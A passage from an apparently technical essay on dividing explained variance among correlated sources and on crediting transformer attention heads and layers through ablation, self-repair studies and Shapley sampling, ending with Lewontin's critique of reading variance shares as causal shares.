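Thomas, Zumbo and colleagues proved the equality for two sources in 2014 but, as Grömping recounts, still recommended that researchers stop using relative weights, arguing that the theory behind them is flawed. They objected to the last step, which traces credit from z₁ and z₂ back to the sources. The prediction is a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂, and each of these is a weighted sum of the sources, so this step would seem to require the coefficients that express z₁ and z₂ in terms of the sources. Relative weights instead use the coefficients that express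 the sources in terms of z₁ and z₂. An older method by Green, Carroll and DeSarbo uses the first set, but critics objected that coefficients on correlated sources are a poor guide to importance, which was the original problem.

Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, answer that the last step needs no such interpretation. They describe a family of rules that first make the sources uncorrelated and then reallocate the credit. They accept any reallocation that distributes all the credit and makes no share negative, and they judge each rule by how closely it approximates the Shapley value.

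This is a reasonable defence of relative weights as a shortcut, but it doesn't give them an independent meaning. The family also includes rules that are clearly not neutral. For example, suppose z₁ is source 1 itself, z₂ is the standardised residual of source 2, and each source is assigned all the credit for its own new variable. The shares are then 0.360 and 0.053, the same as in a sequential regression that enters source 1 first.

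Wallard (2015), in *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors*, likewise warns that the agreement between relative weights and Shapley shares for two sources follows from simple trigonometry and doesn't show that either is valid. The weighting by squared coefficients doesn't produce an exact sum for every set of uncorrelated variables, although Wallard states that it does. With source 1 and the residual of source 2 as the new variables, the weighting gives shares of 0.360 and 0.130, which add up to 0.490. Chang and Chen's version rescales the proportions to add up to one for each new variable, and the shares become 0.288 and 0.125.

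To test the approximation, Chang and Chen simulated three to ten sources with a wide range of correlations and a joint R² of 0.8. The typical error of a relative weight was 0.01 to 0.02. Agreement with the Shapley ranking, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.94 with three sources to 0.88 with ten. When they replaced the closest set of uncorrelated variables with principal components, agreement was about zero.

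When all the sources overlap heavily, relative weights err systematically, pulling the shares closer together than the Shapley value does. Chang and Chen show this with ratings of job performance, where seven dimensions predict an overall rating with an R² of 0.75. The strongest dimension gets 21.3% of the explained variance by the Shapley value but 19.1% by relative weights, while the weakest gets 9.9% by the Shapley value and 10.6% by relative weights. Written and oral communication moves from fifth place to third. The method of Green and colleagues came closer to the Shapley value in this case, but it goes wrong when the other sources predict one source almost perfectly.

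Wallard proposes a simpler shortcut that mixes each source's first-in and last-in shares. The weights are the same for every source and are chosen so that the results add up to R². For two sources, this again gives the Shapley shares. In Nalborczyk's example with three sources, it comes within 0.001 of them. It needs only the regressions on each source alone, on all sources but one, and on all sources together, so 20 sources require 41 regressions.

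For hidden states, neither shortcut seems to be needed often. Sampling more orders of entry reduces the error of an estimated Shapley share, but more computation doesn't reduce the error of a relative weight. Relative weights also treat each column as a separate source, so the researcher would have to add up the weights for the current word's indicator columns, and recoding those columns could change the sum.

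### When the target is itself a sum

Economists who study inequality start from a total that they know exactly. Shorrocks (1982), in *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, divides income into parts such as earnings, investment income and transfer payments, and asks how much each contributes to total inequality. The rule that economists associate with this work is

share of a component = Cov(component, total) / Var(total).

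A total is the sum of its components, so its variance is the sum of the components' covariances with it. The residual stream is such a total. Since it is a vector, we compute each component's share by summing its covariance with the total over all coordinates, then dividing by the total's summed variance.

Pratt's product is the same rule applied to a regression, where the components are the parts of the prediction and the error. In the two-source example, the two parts of the prediction have shares of 0.280 and 0.133, and the error has 0.587. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used a similar rule to calculate token contributions for attention layers, but without subtracting the means. Houghton and colleagues' shares for word, class and interaction also follow this idea. In theory, these shares can't be negative, because a balanced design makes the three effects uncorrelated.

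Components of a network are correlated, so their shares can be negative. Suppose a coordinate is the sum of two components, A with a variance of 9 and B with a variance of 4, and their covariance is −5. The coordinate's variance is 9 + 4 + 2(−5) = 3.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own variance | 9 | 4 | |
| Covariance with the other component | −5 | −5 | |
| Covariance with the total | 4 | −1 | 3 |
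| Share | 133% | −33% | 100% |

The rule adds half of the cross term of −10 to each component's own variance. Regression would divide the variance differently. A alone predicts 59% of the total's variance, B alone predicts 8%, and together they predict all of it, so the Shapley shares of R² are 75% for A and 25% for B. The regression on B alone can use a negative coefficient to predict the total, because B tends to be low when the total is high, whereas the network adds B to the sum with a fixed weight of one.

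### Reading a negative share

B's share of −33% means that B tends to be low when the total is high. The share also determines the effect of a small change in B's size. If B's output became 1% larger while A's stayed as recorded, the variance of the total would fall by about 0.66% (2 × 1% × 33%).

Large changes have a different effect. Removing B entirely would raise the total's variance from 3 to 9, so B reduces the variance by 6, rather than by the 1 that its covariance of −1 might suggest. Removing A would raise the variance to 4. Each component cancels most of the other, and nothing in the data shows that B opposes A rather than the reverse.

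B's share is negative only because B is smaller than A. Suppose B's output doubles while its correlation with A stays the same. B's variance is then 16, the covariance is −10 and the total's variance is 5. B's share is now 120% and A's is −20%, although A has not changed. In a sum of two components, a negative share therefore means that the component is the smaller of two that partly cancel each other.

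When there are two components, the one that varies less has a negative share if their correlation is below minus the ratio of its standard deviation to the other's. In GPT-2 Medium's residual stream, the embedding and the sum of everything the layers add to it have a cosine similarity of about −0.35. If their correlation across tokens were the same, the embedding's share would be negative once its standard deviation fell below 35% of the rest's. The share would probably be small, about −3% if the embedding's standard deviation were 10% of the rest's.

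Setting negative shares to zero, as some researchers do with negative R² values, hides the cancellation between sources. In the example, A would have 133% and B 0%, or 100% and 0% after rescaling. B would then look irrelevant, even though the total's variance would triple without it. Taking absolute values and rescaling gives 80% and 20%, which also hides the cancellation.

Clipping also makes the result depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. Suppose B consists of two attention heads whose covariances with the total are 1 and −2. Their shares are 33% and −67%, which add up to B's −33%. After clipping, the heads' shares are 33% and 0%, but B's share is 0% if it is treated as a single source. If a long list of shares is hard to read, it is better to report the positive and negative shares separately, with the sum of each.

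### Percentages of explained variance

Many papers divide each share by R² so that the sources add up to 100%. Percentages suit a comparison of sources within one regression, but they can reverse a comparison between layers. In this invented example, the source's share of the total variance rises by half while its percentage falls:

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| R² of all sources | 0.40 | 0.75 |
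| Source's share of total variance | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Other sources' share of total variance | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Source's percentage of R² | 50% | 40% |

The source explains more variance in the later layer, but its percentage falls because the other sources have gained even more. A reader who sees only the percentages will wrongly conclude that the source matters less there.

A source's share also depends on which other sources the researcher includes. If adding an uncorrelated source to the regression raises R² from 0.40 to 0.75, a source that explains 0.20 of the total variance falls from 50% to 27% of the explained variance, even though its relation to the hidden state hasn't changed.

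Percentages are also noisier than the shares behind them when R² is small. Hentschel points out that the denominator, R², adds its own estimation error, and recommends testing whether the contribution itself differs from zero. Suppose a source contributes 0.01 on every set of held-out documents, while R² varies between 0.01 and 0.03 because of the other sources. Its percentage then varies between 33% and 100%. If two sources contribute 0.05 and −0.04, for an R² of 0.01, their percentages are 500% and −400%.

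Economists use a closely parallel method in forecasting, the generalised forecast-error decomposition. It calculates each series' share as if that series came first, so it doesn't need the ordering that the Cholesky decomposition requires. For a forecast one period ahead, the share is the squared correlation between the two series' errors. With the earlier correlation of 0.5, series 2 accounts for 100% of the variance of its own error and series 1 for 25%, so the shares add up to 125%.

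The shares add up to more than the total because they count the overlap twice, as first-in shares do. A common remedy is to divide each share by their sum, which turns 100% and 25% into 80% and 20%. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the original shares are 100% and 64%, and the rescaled ones are 61% and 39%. Series 2's share of its own error seems to have fallen from 80% to 61%, although only the overlap has grown.

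Rescaled values of this kind are hard to interpret. The original 25% was the variance that series 1 could predict by itself, but the rescaled 20% is not the variance of anything. It seems best to publish the original shares and their sum next to the rescaled ones, because the sum shows how much overlap the rescaling has hidden. For a hidden state, the share of total variance and the joint R² serve the same purpose.

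### Different rules for a case of suppression

The rules give fairly similar results in the two-source example but diverge in the earlier suppression case, where text length is useful only for correcting a topic score.

| Rule | Two-source example | Topic score and length |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value and relative weights | 0.262 and 0.152 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| CAR scores | 0.270 and 0.143 | 0.85 and 0.15 |
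| Pratt's product | 0.280 and 0.133 | 1 and 0 |
| PMVD | 0.312 and 0.102 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

Pratt's product gives length a share of zero because length has zero correlation with the coordinate, even though its coefficient is −1. This violates the requirement Grömping calls inclusion, that every source with a nonzero coefficient should get a nonzero share. All the other rules in the table satisfy it.

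Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Pratt's product measures how much each source's part of the full prediction moves with the target. The coordinate depends on topic and not on length, so shares of 1 for topic and 0 for length fairly describe the hidden state. The Shapley value measures the average rise in R² from adding a source to a regression and re-estimating the coefficients. Adding length raises R² by 0.5 if the regression already includes the topic score and by 0 otherwise, so 0.25 fairly describes its average usefulness as a predictor. Relative weights are useful only as far as they approximate the Shapley value. The covariance rule applies when the components and their weights are known, and measures how much each recorded component moves with the total.

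A researcher deciding whether to measure length at all needs its unique variance, which is 0.5. The topic score's unique variance is 1. These add up to 1.5, which is not R², so shares that must add up to R² can't both equal the unique variances.

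## Crediting attention heads and layers by removing them

The covariance rule credits a component for what it wrote while the whole network was running, so it can't show what the network would have done without that component. In the earlier sum of A and B, removing B raised the total's variance from 3 to 9, but this assumed that A's output stayed the same. In a transformer, later components read the residual stream that earlier ones have added to, so removing one component can change the output of every component after it.

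Researchers study these changes by ablation. They remove a component's output or replace it with a neutral value and let the rest of the network run as usual.

### The value of a set of components

Dividing credit by ablation requires a number v(S) for each set S of components. This number takes the place of R² in the subset table. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) define v(S) as the network's performance when only the components in S work normally. They replace the outputs of all other components and leave the weights unchanged.

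Performance can be accuracy on a task or the logit of the correct next token, which is the model's output score for that token. If the question is about a later hidden state, v(S) can measure fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − (mean squared distance between the ablated and the original state) / (variance of the original state).

This is the formula for R², with the ablated network's state in place of a regression's prediction. A regression on fewer sources estimates new coefficients, but an ablated network keeps the weights it learned with every component in place, so adding a component can lower v(S). The empty set can also have a value above zero, since a network without any heads may still get some answers right. The Shapley shares then add up to the full network's value minus the empty set's.

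### Zero, mean and resampled replacement

The value of a set also depends on what replaces the missing outputs. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average output, and resample ablation inserts its output for a different text.

Suppose a component adds an amount with mean 3 and variance 1 to a coordinate whose total variance is 4, and nothing else in the network responds to its removal.

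| Replacement | Mean squared error | Fidelity | Credit for the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 + 3² = 10 | −1.50 | 2.50 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Resampled | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Mean ablation comes closest to explained variance. Zero ablation also credits the component for the constant 3, which carries no information about the text. Resampling counts the variance twice, once for the missing output and once for the unrelated output that replaces it.

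Replacing a component's value can strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) study models that judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. They place every replacement on a scale where +1 is the component's actual value, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting it to 2 removes the signal for both. Setting it to zero gives −2 for the true statement, which reverses and doubles the signal, and +2 for the false one, which doubles the signal in its original direction. Resampling from this pair gives +1 or −1, depending on which statement supplies the replacement.

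### Either head or both heads

Even with a fixed replacement, a head's credit depends on which other heads are present. Suppose a correct answer has a value of 1 and two heads, A and B, can produce it. In one network either head is enough, and in another both are necessary.

| | Either head suffices | Both heads necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither head | 0 | 0 |
| Value with one head | 1 | 0 |
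| Value with both heads | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for A, removed from the full model | 0 | 1 |
| Credit for A, added to the empty model | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley share of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either of two heads suffices for the answer, removing one changes nothing, so each head gets a credit of 0 even though the answer depends entirely on the pair. If both are necessary, each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to twice the effect. Each head's Shapley share is 1/2 in both networks, so the shares don't distinguish between them. The counterpart of shared variance does distinguish them. It is the sum of the values of each head alone minus the value of the pair, which is 1 in the first network and −1 in the second. Redundant heads therefore resemble sources with positive shared variance, and jointly necessary heads resemble a case of suppression.

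Groups of heads in language models often fall between these two cases. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal raises the probability of a target class above 0.5. In 50 sets of two or more heads, removing any one head alone did not achieve this. The search guarantees that result, because it adds a second head only when removing a single head is not enough.

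Restoring heads is more informative, because if either of two heads sufficed, restoring one would recover all the lost accuracy. Over all 54 sets, including those with a single head, the ablated models answered a median of 4 out of 15 items correctly. Restoring the best single head raised the median to 5.5, and restoring all of them raised it to 8, close to the intact models' 8.5.

### Self-repair in the first experiments

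Some redundancy appears only after a component is removed, when later components change their output and make up for the missing one. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, the removal method credits a component with less than it contributed in the intact network.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that later layers can compensate for a removed one in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output for other prompts. They then compared the drop in the leading token's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that logit through the residual stream. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it should be at least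 as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

McGrath and colleagues found two causes of self-repair. A later attention layer began to contribute more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, which means the compensation was predictable but not necessarily complete. An earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they found self-repair in a model trained without it.

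In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens run through Pythia 1B. If a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit is 0.5 and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single mechanism.

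Possibly 30% of the self-repair involved no change in any other component. Before it computes logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, and the division then enlarges everything that remains. With S for the factor before removal and S′ for the factor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

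If the original logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The size of this effect depends on what replaces the removed output. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 for 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

### Self-repair and model size

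Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with size in six Pythia models. They used prompts like Munigety's, where the correct next word is the name that occurs only once, and measured how far its logit exceeds that of the repeated name. They then removed heads that retrieve the correct name from the text and divided the outcome exactly:

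loss in the margin = contribution removed − released suppression − backup − normalisation.

Released suppression comes from heads that lower the logit of a name the model already favours. These heads subtract less when the model favours the name less. Backup is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and normalisation is the effect of dividing by length.

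When the removed contribution was 0.5 logits, the response in the 410-million-parameter model added back 0.55, so the correct name ended slightly further ahead than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 was lost. One reason is that the intact small model has more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the larger model.

In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed a larger contribution and prevented selected heads from responding by fixing their outputs at the original values:

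| Quantity, in logits | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss with all responses allowed | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss with selected backup heads fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss with suppression heads fixed as well | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The retrieval heads in the small model would seem useless or slightly harmful if judged only by removing them, although they contribute 0.80 of a margin of about 4.3. In the large model, backup heads still prevent a further loss of 0.30, but other changes offset much of this benefit. These results come from one task and models of up to 12 billion parameters, so they don't show whether self-repair keeps shrinking in much larger models.

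### Repair without a reaction to damage

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation called self-repair comes from opposition that exists before anything is removed, although the term suggests that components react to damage. In versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. The team weakened these neurons in steps and measured what 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict.

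For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly as the main signal weakened. In 52 cases the trend opposed the main neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The count of 52 doesn't represent the whole network, because the researchers chose candidates whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

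A counterweight is enough to produce apparent repair. Suppose a main neuron contributes 1 by itself, and a counterweight subtracts 0.4 only when the main neuron is active. Together they contribute 0.6.

| | Main neuron | Counterweight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit when removed from the full model | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Credit when added to the empty model | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley share | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

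Removing the main neuron causes a loss of only 0.6 because the counterweight's 0.4 disappears with it. The counterweight follows the same rule before and after the removal.

Layers similarly oppose the output of earlier layers in ordinary use. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposing output changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer therefore also removes much of the correction that would have followed it.

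Counterweights probably account for much of self-repair, but not all. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the linear rule, and all seven acted as counterweights. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to normalisation, far below the earlier estimate of 30%. The different interventions may explain the gap, since replacing one neuron's value with another natural value does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

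### Removing many heads at once

If the effects of heads added up, researchers could score each head separately and sum the scores for any set. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested a version of this assumption in Pythia 410M. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and they measured how much switching between these two mixes shifts the model's preference between two answer words. They calculated each head's direct contribution to the shift in the intact model, summed the contributions for a set of heads, and compared the sum with the result of setting all those heads to zero at once.

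For each of four ways to order the symbols, the correlation between the sum and the joint effect across 500 sets was between 0.84 and 0.92. Sums are therefore a useful guide to which sets matter, but they predict only 71% to 85% of the variance in the joint effects. The correlation is also not affected by any difference in scale between the sums and the joint effects.

Li and colleagues therefore choose heads by their joint effect, adding at each step the head that most improves the score of the whole set. The score combines how much of the shift disappears under ablation with how well the heads' outputs from the opposite prompts reproduce it. Sets of the same size chosen by ranking single heads scored 1% to 10% lower, so ignoring interactions made a fairly small difference here.

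They also tested every subset of several pools of eight heads. Adding a head lowered the score in 17% to 31% of cases. These drops aren't strong evidence of interaction, because the score penalises overshooting, which can happen even if effects add up exactly. For example, if one head accounts for 0.8 of a shift of 1 and another for 0.7, removing both turns the shift into −0.5. This is half the original size, so the ablation score is 0.5, down from 0.8 with only the first head removed.

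Interactions can also make a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. In the models with two main neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that slightly weakening both changed the later directions by more than weakening each one separately did in total. When they weakened only one, the other still carried part of the signal.

Removing enough heads damages any model, so testing a larger set of heads requires a baseline. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. They ranked each model's heads in five ways and set them to zero cumulatively, starting from the top of each ranking. As the baseline, they subtracted the average accuracy after removing the same number of random heads.

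| Basis of the ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the correct answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attention to the symbol that occurs once | at most 0.3 points | |

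In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 800 heads that best fit the last description lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%, so we need this baseline before crediting the selected heads with the eight-point drop.

The first ranking identified 125 heads whose removal alone brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The random baseline, which removes 800 of the 5,120 heads, includes about 20 of those 125 on average. Removing the heads that attend to the single symbol may do less damage than the random baseline mainly because that set contains fewer of those 125. The result also doesn't rule out that the heads in that set do something useful that heads outside it can replace.

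Cumulative ablation is a sequential decomposition that starts from the full model, so a head's credit depends on its place in the ranking. Accuracy in Llama 3.1 70B had fallen to zero by the time 800 heads from the first ranking were removed, so no later head could receive any credit.

### Estimating Shapley shares by sampling

Averaging over orders of removal avoids this dependence on one ranking. BERT, an older language model, has 144 attention heads in its smaller version, and these have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers therefore sample:

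1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Remove them one at a time from the full network, and measure performance after each removal.
3. Credit each component with the drop that follows its removal.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

Removing BERT's components in one order takes 144 evaluations, each over the whole test set. To reduce this work, Ghorbani and Zou stop removing components once performance falls below a threshold and credit the rest with zero for that order. They also keep a confidence interval for each component and stop sampling it once the interval shows whether it belongs among the most important. In an image network with 2,976 filters, units that each detect one visual pattern, this second method reduced the number of samples from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most filters. Stopping each order early reduced the computation by roughly another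 factor of ten.

They then used mean ablation to estimate shares for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the ten filters with the largest shares lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the method to the heads of BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They trained small additions to each model so that it could tell which of two sentences is grammatical, then estimated a share for every head on each of 67 grammatical constructions. Related constructions, including those that restrict words like "ever" to certain contexts, tended to depend on similar heads. Removing the top ten heads for a construction (7% of all heads) considerably reduced accuracy.

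They stop sampling a head once they are 90% confident that its share is positive or negative, so the estimates are more reliable for the sign of the share than for its size. This can still be slow because their stopping rule includes a term of about 10.2 divided by the number of samples, so a head that raises accuracy by one percentage point needs more than 1,000 samples.

Models have fewer layers than attention heads, but removing several layers usually ruins the output. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore removes at most four layers and samples mainly neighbouring ones. For a 32-layer model, its formula gives 120 samples instead of 4.3 billion. According to the paper, this overestimates the layers' shares because it leaves out many contributions close to zero.

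Restricting the sample to lightly ablated networks can also change the ranking. Fekete and Bjerva stop each order when fewer than half of the heads remain. If the average covers only the first half of each order, a head's partner has already been removed in about a quarter of the cases. A head then gets about 0.25 if either head in the pair suffices and about 0.75 if both are necessary, although its Shapley share is 0.5 in both cases. The truncated average is therefore closer than the Shapley share to the credit from removing one head at a time.

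Another shortcut considers only pairs of heads. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applied a pairwise method to the 704 heads of TinyLlama on 500 mathematical word problems and found the most important heads in layers 8 to 16 of 22. The usual pairwise formula takes a head's own value and adds half of its interaction with every other head. If three heads are all necessary, every single head and every pair has a value of 0, so the formula gives each head 0 instead of 1/3. If any one of the three suffices, each head gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, again instead of 1/3.

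### Networks that never occur in training

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of intact components, so about half of the average comes from networks missing more than half of their components. The model never ran in that state during training. Verdinelli and Wasserman objected to averaging over small regressions that nobody would use, but those regressions at least have the best coefficients for the sources they include. Ghorbani and Zou don't retrain the ablated networks, because even brief retraining for each subset would take too much computation. A component's share may therefore partly reflect how a heavily ablated network fails.

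This is less of a problem if the aim is to compress the model. Someone who plans to remove half of the heads needs to know how the remaining network performs, however unnatural it is. For questions about the intact model, several methods keep the ablated networks closer to normal, but each has a drawback.

One method is to replace missing outputs with realistic ones. Li and colleagues compared eight combinations of replacement methods on the same sets of heads, including random values with the same averages and covariances as real outputs. The heads mattered under all eight. But on a scale where 1 means that the effect disappears completely, the lowest ablation score for a set was between 0.52 and 0.81, depending on how the symbols were ordered. They warn that matching averages and covariances doesn't guarantee a state that the model would naturally produce.

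A mixture-of-experts model normally runs with only some of its components, because a router selects a few feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. *SHAPE* (2026) estimates Shapley-style scores for experts from the combinations the router selects. This answers the objection for experts, but attention heads in ordinary transformers have no such router.

Ahmad and colleagues instead keep the component in place and vary its signal within the range that occurs naturally. The linear relationships they found no longer hold beyond that range, so zero ablation may produce a different response from a normal change in the signal. But small changes can't reveal every kind of importance. If either of two heads is enough, weakening or removing one has no effect while the other is intact, so a researcher has to disable both to learn that the model needs one of them.

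## Testing whether a share of variance is a share of the cause

Researchers can't switch off a text's topic the way they can switch off an attention head, so for properties of the text, a variance share is often the only evidence available. A small example proves that no rule for dividing R² can, on its own, justify treating that share as the part of the hidden state that the property causes.

### The same shares from two causal processes

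Suppose a topic score and a score for the current word correlate 0.8. One coordinate of the hidden state correlates 0.64 with topic and 0.8 with word, and all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. At least two processes produce exactly these correlations. In one, topic causes word:

word = 0.8 × topic + 0.6 × noise

state = 0.8 × word + 0.6 × other noise

In the other, word causes topic:

topic = 0.8 × word + 0.6 × noise

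state = 0.8 × word + 0.6 × other noise

The first process applies when a writer picks a subject and then chooses words to suit it. The second applies when a classifier computes the topic score from the text, because the words then determine the score.

In both processes, only word directly affects the state. If topic causes word, topic affects the state indirectly: raising topic by 1 raises word by 0.8 and the state by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If word causes topic, changing topic does not change the state. Topic and the state still have a correlation of 0.64, but only because word affects both.

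The subset table is the same in both cases. Topic alone has an R² of 0.410, word alone has 0.640, and both together have 0.640. Topic's Shapley share is therefore (0.410 + 0) / 2 = 0.205, and word's is (0.640 + 0.230) / 2 = 0.435.

Other rules have the same problem. Pratt's product and PMVD give topic a share of zero, which is right if word causes topic but misses the indirect effect if topic causes word. Entering topic first gives it 0.410, which is right only if topic causes word. Any rule that uses only the correlations must give the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong about at least one of them. If the noise is normally distributed, the two processes produce the same joint distribution, so no amount of text would be enough to distinguish them.

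### Lewontin's argument

Geneticists had this dispute about heritability, the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences account for. Some writers had concluded from the high heritability of IQ scores that spending more on schools would achieve little. The geneticist Richard Lewontin rejected this inference in his 1974 article *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), arguing that a division of variance is not a division of causes.

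If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each of them laid. We can't divide the wall this way if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Genes and environment work together like the mixer and the bricklayer, so it makes no sense to credit some centimetres of a person's height to each. Analysis of variance instead divides deviations from the population's average. Lewontin objects that this is a different problem, because the result depends on which genotypes and environments are common in that population. A genetic share can be small because the trait hardly responds to the genes, or because nearly everyone has the same ones.

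For a hidden state, the population is the sample of text. In the earlier example with "walk" and "run", the share of variance that grammatical class predicts alone rose from 29% to 69% when only the frequencies changed.

That example also illustrates Lewontin's point that removing a source of variation can increase the total. In the balanced sample, the average states had a variance of 14, and class accounted for 4 of it. If every use were a noun, the averages for the two words would be 2 and 6, with a variance of 4. If every use were a verb, they would be 4 and 12, with a variance of 16. Holding class constant can therefore raise the variance, because the two words differ more as verbs than as nouns.

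Lewontin allows an exception when the effects of the sources add up. A change in one source then has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so differences measured in one population also hold elsewhere. The shares of variance can still change between populations, because they depend on how much each source varies. Finding little interaction in a sample is also weak evidence that effects add up in general, because an interaction may not show up over a narrow range of conditions.

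Lewontin would rather measure the norm of reaction, which gives the trait's value for each genotype in each environment. When the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes was plotted against three temperatures, the patterns differed so much that many of the lines crossed. Nobody can measure the norm of reaction for complex human traits, because the same person can't be raised in several environments. Measuring it is much easier for a language model, because a researcher can run the same network on any text.

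### Replies to Lewontin

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology agree that heritability is a misleading guide to the genetic causes of human traits, but some defend a causal reading. Their main reply is that a causal claim can be true in one population without being true in all of them.

Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, points out that we can know sugar consumption causes diabetes without knowing the mechanism or having studied every possible environment. Egeland concludes only that a heritability above zero makes it more probable that genetic differences cause some of the variation. Egeland sets aside cases with large interactions or strong correlations between genes and environment. This limits the argument's use for hidden states, where sources are usually correlated.

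Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, agrees with the philosopher Neven Sesardic, who argued against Lewontin that local causes are still causes. But Oftedal doubts Sesardic's further claim that results carry over to similar environments, because it is hard to know which differences between environments matter. A researcher who applies results from news articles to fiction has the same difficulty. Bourrat, in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, treats this partly as a problem of stability, meaning how well a causal relation holds when conditions change.

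Lu and Bourrat (2022) give a more precise reply in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*. They ask what would happen to the variance if every individual had the same genotype, using invented plant heights for two genotypes in three equally common environments. In one example, the heights are 5, 10 and 15 for genotype 1 and 15, 20 and 25 for genotype 2, so the effects of genotype and environment add up. In the other, the heights for genotype 2 are 27, 20 and 13, so the effects interact.

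| | Effects add up | Effects interact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of genotype | 60% | 50.3% |
| Fall in variance if all plants have genotype 1 | 60% | 66.4% |
| Fall in variance if all plants have genotype 2 | 60% | 34.2% |

The share is exactly the fall in variance from removing genetic differences if the effects add up, but only the average of two different falls if they interact. The average also applies to "walk" and "run", where making every use a noun lowers the variance by 10 and making every use a verb raises it by 2. The average fall is therefore 4, which is the variance that word class accounts for.

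This gives a share a causal meaning only if the sources are independent, as in a balanced design. In the example with topic and word, holding topic constant would lower the variance by 0.41 if topic causes word and by 0 if word causes topic. The Shapley share is 0.205, which matches neither of these reductions.

Even a correct causal share may not answer a practical question. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, extends Lewontin's criticism with another invented field of plants. Average heights are 80, 50 and 20 for three fertilisers and 55, 50 and 45 for three breeds, so fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance. But a farmer might have to choose between switching every plant to the best breed and raising the proportion that gets the best fertiliser from a third to 40%, with the other plants split equally between the other two fertilisers. Switching breeds adds 5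 units to the average height, while changing the fertiliser mix adds 3. Which cause is stronger depends on which changes we compare, and a share of variance doesn't specify those changes.

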